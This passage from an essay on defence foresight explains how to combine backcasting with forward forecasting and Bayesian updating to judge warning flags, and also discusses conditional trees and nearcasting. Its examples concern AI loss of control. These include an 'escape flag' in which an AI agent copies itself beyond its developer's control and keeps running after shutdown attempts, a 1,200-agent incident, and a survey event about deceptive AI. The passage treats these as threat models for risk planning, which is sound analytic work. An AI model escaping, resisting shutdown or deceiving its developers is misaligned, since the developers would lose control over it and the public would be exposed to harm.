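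People also remember the exercises that proved accurate. "What 2026 Looks Like" is famous partly because so much of it came true, and hardly anyone rereads the 2021 scenarios that were wrong. RAND had nine AGI scenarios in use by autumn 2025, and Robot Insurgency attracts attention now because it resembles what happened in July. Suppose each of the nine had an independent 10% chance of resembling a real event within two years. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, even if the writers had no special foresight.

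The West Point exercise contains a hit of this kind. One of its futures is set at the Games of the XXXIV Olympiad in Los Angeles. In August 2016, the city was still bidding for the XXXIII Games, in 2024. A year later it won the XXXIV Games, in 2028, instead. The story has the right city and number, but 2028 is two years after the period the workshop was studying, so the group may have miscounted.

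## Combining the two methods in one study

A defence ministry can use both methods without knowing which is more accurate, because each provides one of the two estimates it needs to judge how worried to be when a warning sign appears. Analysts work backward to estimate how likely the sign is to appear if the end state is coming, and forward to estimate how likely it is to appear if the end state is not coming.

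### How much a flag should change an estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives an end state a 5% chance and a flag appears in 90% of the paths to it. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 reach the end state, and 45 of those contain the flag. If the flag also appears in 30% of the other 950 futures, there are 285 false alarms, and seeing the flag raises the probability of the end state from 5% to about 14% (45 of 330). If it appears in 80% of the other futures, there are 760 false alarms, and seeing it raises the probability only to about 6% (45 of 805).

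The general formula is:

P = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

p is the probability of the end state before the flag appears, and P is the probability afterwards. The flag appears with probability a if the end state is coming and b if it is not. A team that works only backward learns a, which is 90% in both examples, and can't tell whether the flag should nearly triple its estimate or barely change it.

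If a flag has not appeared by its last useful date, its absence is also evidence. In the example with 285 false alarms, 670 futures lack the flag and only five of them reach the end state, so the flag's absence lowers the probability of the end state from 5% to about 0.7%.

Teams can easily misestimate *a* by counting routes. If nine of the ten routes contain a flag, *a* is 90% only if all ten routes are equally likely. If the one route without the flag is as likely as the other nine together, *a* is 50%.

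### Two flags for a loss-of-control event

Under the middle definition of loss of control given earlier, AI systems cut off an essential service for at least a million people by 31 December 2029 and keep running for 14 days despite attempts to shut them down. Two flags might warn of this. Both have a deadline of 31 December 2028, so a flag that appears on that date leaves defenders at most a year to act.

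- **Cyberattack flag:** a government reports that attackers used AI in a cyberattack that took a public service offline.
- **Escape flag:** an outside investigator confirms that an AI agent copied itself to computers its developer did not control and ran for 72 hours after the developer tried to stop it.

The cyberattack flag has arguably appeared already. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced work and pensions ministry services offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's cyber security agency had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of that rise, but attacks like these will probably continue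 in both calm and disastrous futures.

Nothing in public accounts of the Hugging Face incident would meet the escape flag. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has warned that some hacking incidents in 2027 could involve self-replicating AI worms or agents operating in the wild. This is one person's warning, so the chances in this table are again invented, with a starting probability of 5%.

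| Flag | Chance if the event is coming | Chance if it is not | Probability of the event if the flag appears | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Escape | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2.2% |

A team that ranked flags by how many paths contain them would choose the cyberattack flag, which is nearly useless as a warning. The escape flag is far better, but it misses 40% of the disasters, so the ministry would still need other flags. The 60% it catches should include only paths in which investigators confirm the escape before the deadline and early enough for defenders to act, which rules out an escape the day before the blackout.

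### A study with two teams

If the same people estimate both chances, the story they have just written may influence how common they think its flags are. A coordinator can reduce this risk by assigning each estimate to a different team and keeping the teams apart until both have committed to their numbers.

1. The backward team receives the full definition of the end state. The forward team receives only the subject, the data and the year at which to stop.
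2. The backward team builds at least two routes, with a latest date for each step, and estimates how likely each flag would be if the end state were coming.
3. The forward team projects the relevant trends and writes down what it expects each year, with a range of dates.
4. The coordinator strips the story from the backward team's conditions and flags, mixes them with unrelated events, and asks the forward team for a date or a probability for each.
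5. The teams meet and compare dates and conditions wherever their paths cover the same step.
6. They trace each gap to an error or write it down as an assumed jump.

The forward team estimates the flag's overall chance, which includes the few futures that reach the end state. The coordinator has to remove those futures to get the flag's chance in the rest. If the forward team gives a flag a 33% chance, and the backward team gives the end state a 5% chance and the flag a 90% chance of appearing on the way to it, then 4.5 of the 33 percentage points (5% × 90%) come from futures that reach the end state. Dividing the remaining 28.5 points by the 95% of futures that don't reach it gives 30%. The same calculation can show that the teams' estimates are inconsistent. If the forward team had given the flag only a 3% chance, the two sets of estimates could not both be right, because the backward team's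 imply a chance of at least 4.5%.

Suppose the backward team concludes that, by the end of June 2029, agents must be able to carry out a break-in that takes skilled people 640 hours. The forward team doesn't expect this ability until March 2031, which is 21 months too late. The backward team may have set the requirement too high. If the agents could steal passwords instead of finding new software faults, the job might take skilled people 320 hours, which would shorten the gap by six months if the doubling time is six months. Or the forward team's date may be too late because it relied on a test that allows only one attempt, whereas real attackers can retry.

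If the teams find no error, the route assumes a jump above the trend. Twenty-one months is 3.5 doublings, so the route needs agents to handle break-ins about 11 times as long as the trend implies. The report should state the size of the jump, a possible cause and its probability. If forecasters give the jump a 10% chance, the route as written can be at most 10% likely.

A forward date can be earlier than the backward one without contradicting it, because backward dates are the latest possible. But if the forward team expects the ability in June 2028, a gate that protects against it has to be ready a year earlier than the backward chain implied.

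Some differences between the two teams' results concern conditions rather than dates. The forward team may assume that grid operators keep their manual controls, while the backward team's route depends on operators having scrapped them. The teams can find such differences by each assigning its own probabilities to the steps in the other's chain. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests this kind of swap because correcting a flawed model is easier than building one.

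#### Forecasts and revisions

After the meeting, people who were on neither team should estimate, for every flag, how likely the end state is if the flag appears by its deadline and how likely it is if the flag doesn't. People who write good scenarios aren't necessarily good forecasters. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* treats forecasting by human judgement as a separate method from scenario work, and cites research showing that some people are better at such forecasting than others and that training helps.

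The ministry then needs a schedule, agreed before any flag appears.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every month | Check the named public sources for flags |
| Within a week of a flag | Have someone outside the study confirm that it meets the definition, then start from the forecast written for that case |
| When a flag's deadline passes | Use the forecast for its absence, and redraw any route that needed the flag |
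| Every three months | Re-estimate how often each remaining flag would appear anyway |
| Every year, or when a trend leaves its projected range | Repeat the study with some new people in each team |

The three-monthly check matters because flags become less informative over time. A government report of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, might have been a clearer warning a few years ago than it would be now. Staff should also keep every old forecast so that reviewers can score it later.

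### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method close to this one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) specified an end state in which AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability for the end state, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly raise that probability. Most worked through three dates in turn, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

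A conditional tree starts from a fixed future, like a backcast, but McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees filled theirs in from the earliest date forward. The researchers did not try the reverse order, which they think would probably produce quite different answers. They don't know whether those answers would be better.

They rated questions by how much the answer would change a forecaster's mind on average, allowing for how likely each answer is. In a slightly simplified form, the share of uncertainty that a flag removes is:

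1 − (f × H(P₁) + (1 − f) × H(P₀)) / H(p)

The flag has an overall probability f of appearing. The end state's probability is p at the start, P₁ if the flag appears and P₀ if it doesn't. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty, which is zero when the probability is 0% or 100% and highest when it is 50%. On this measure, the invented cyberattack flag removes 0.4% of the uncertainty and the invented escape flag removes 25%. The best question in a survey of superforecasters removed 6.3%, and the best among AI experts removed 14.7%, so a real flag that removed 25% would be exceptional.

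The experts' answers also show why a backcast alone isn't enough to choose between flags. One event for 2030 was a finding that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. Another was AI systems shutting many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The experts gave extinction a 17% chance on average, and we can estimate from their other answers how likely they thought each event was.

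| Event by 2030 | Overall chance | Chance if extinction is coming | Chance if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI | 66% | 73% | 65% |
| People shut out by AI | 37% | 70% | 30% |

An analyst working back from extinction would rate the two events almost equally. Only the last column shows that the second is a much stronger warning. The figures combine averages from five experts per event, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measure of the risk.

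Forecasters also need to judge flags together. Superforecasters assessed four warning events one at a time, and multiplying the events' average effects would raise the risk of extinction about 1,400-fold, from a starting average of 0.25% to more than 100%. When seven of them considered all four events at once, they raised their estimate by a factor of only 10.7. The gap is partly due to a few extreme answers that inflated the separate averages, but the events also overlap, since AI that has killed a million people has probably already sought power.

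Even single conditional forecasts proved difficult. Participants often gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other, and survey software prompted them to revise. For example, a participant might give an end state a 5% probability, a flag 40%, and the end state 20% if the flag appears. The last two figures imply that the end state has a probability of at least 8% (40% of 20%), which contradicts the first.

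For 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The difference for later dates could have been chance. The result comes from eight superforecasters, and the website questions were fairly easy to beat because they weren't chosen for this purpose. It also measures how much people expect to change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of the questions to the public, asking for the chance of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't. A ministry could use the same format for its unclassified flags.

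### Scenarios joined to forecast questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a broader combination. Scenario planners commonly hold that the future contains too many possibilities for anyone to assign odds, while forecasters believe they can calculate the odds. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested that planners write several scenarios, identify nearer-term events that would indicate which one is emerging, and ask forecasters for the odds of those events. Scoblic told Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020) that each group has its own form of overconfidence, since modellers may think they can know the future and scenario planners may treat it as if nothing constrained it.

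For a nationalised laboratory, one such question is whether Congress will provide at least $10 billion for government-owned AI computing by 3 February 2028. Forecasters have a better record on questions like this than on the end state. According to McCaslin and colleagues, most studies of forecasting accuracy cover two years or less, and the average question in one well-known tournament stayed open for 214 days.

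A question precise enough to settle is usually too narrow to matter much alone. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the center tried to address this problem with Foretell, a pilot project that asked a crowd for probabilities on specific, near-term questions tied to larger scenarios in technology and security policy. The pilot showed that an institution can run such a system, but not that the system warns anyone earlier. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) described the hope that leaders would be surprised less often by rare events and could decide which preparations should come first.

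### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that key events happen in a world much like today's. In his scenario, a fictional company called Magma believes that within about a year it can build AI capable of transforming science and technology. Magma can delay release by six to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival overtaking it. Nearly everything else stays as it was in 2022.

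Analysts who nearcast fix a future event, as in a backcast, but assume the world around it is much like today's. RAND's Day After players worked under a similar assumption. Karnofsky's main reason for nearcasting was that if transformative AI arrives soon, the world will have changed least and people will have had the least time to prepare. He also thought the scenario was probably unrealistic in one respect, because a world that is ordinary one year and has transformative AI the next must be changing extremely fast.

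Two analysts later estimated the Magma scenario's outcome. One gave the company a 25% chance of avoiding an AI-caused catastrophe, and the other gave it 56%. They estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by 3% and 0.4% of its level, respectively. Even with a shared scenario, their estimates differed more than twofold on the outcome and about sevenfold on the value of extra work, but the scenario did make their disagreement specific enough to argue about.

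Nearcasts go out of date, and Karnofsky wanted people to repeat them and learn from how the advice changed. His 2022 version centred on a model trained through human approval of its actions. A version for 2027 would have to account for large groups of cooperating agents, like the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident.

### Choosing by task

Most defence work doesn't need two full teams. The best starting point depends on what the client has to decide.

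| Task | Start with | What to add from the other method |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis plan for the next 12 to 18 months | A backcast from the crisis, in a world like today's | A check that AI could do what the scenario requires by then |
| The timing of a budget | A forward projection with a range of dates | The lead time of each gate, which gives the last date to commit money |
| Warning indicators | Both methods, in separate teams | Conditional forecasts for each flag |
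| Strategy for ten years or more | Several backcasts, including a dull future and a wanted one | Near-term questions that indicate which future is becoming more likely |

The ministry can time its budget using the three dates projected earlier for a time horizon of one working month: February 2027, September 2027 and July 2028. If a gate takes 18 months to build and must be ready by then, the ministry has to commit the money by August 2025, March 2026 or January 2027. In December 2026, the first two of those deadlines have already passed. The ministry can look for a gate that takes less time to build, or fund this one at once and accept that it may arrive late.

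### The cost and the decimals

One objection to a joint study is that it takes more work and then presents guesses as if they were measurements. McCaslin and colleagues concede that their method was labour-intensive. They also found that experts readily suggested events but were much less willing to estimate their probabilities. For a related project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The experts spent a median of 31 hours on it and the superforecasters a median of 80.

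A ministry can limit costs by writing only one or two questions per interview, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and by running the two-team study only for flags that would trigger an expensive decision.

False precision is the harder problem. Suppose the team knows the escape flag's numbers only within wide ranges: 2% to 10% for the event's starting probability, 40% to 80% for the chance of seeing the flag if the event is coming, and 2% to 15% if it isn't. The event's probability after an escape could then be anywhere from 5% to 82%, so reporting "39%" would be misleading.

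The ranges are still useful for choosing flags, because the escape flag is the better indicator across the whole range. In the worst case, an escape is 2.7 times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't. The cyberattack flag's ratio would be only 1.2 even in its best case, where it always precedes the event and appears in 85% of other futures.

Refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) returns to the dispute between planners who speak of plausibility and forecasters who speak of probability. The difference partly disappears in a budget meeting. If a precaution costs $200 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage, buying it on financial grounds implies that the event has at least a 10% chance, even if nobody writes that down.

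The range of 5% to 82% includes values above and below that 10%, so the team can't yet say whether an escape would justify the purchase. The team could next study how often escapes occur in the futures without a disaster. If they occurred in no more than 5% of those futures, even the most cautious combination of the other numbers would give 14%, and the ministry could decide in advance to buy the precaution as soon as the flag appeared.
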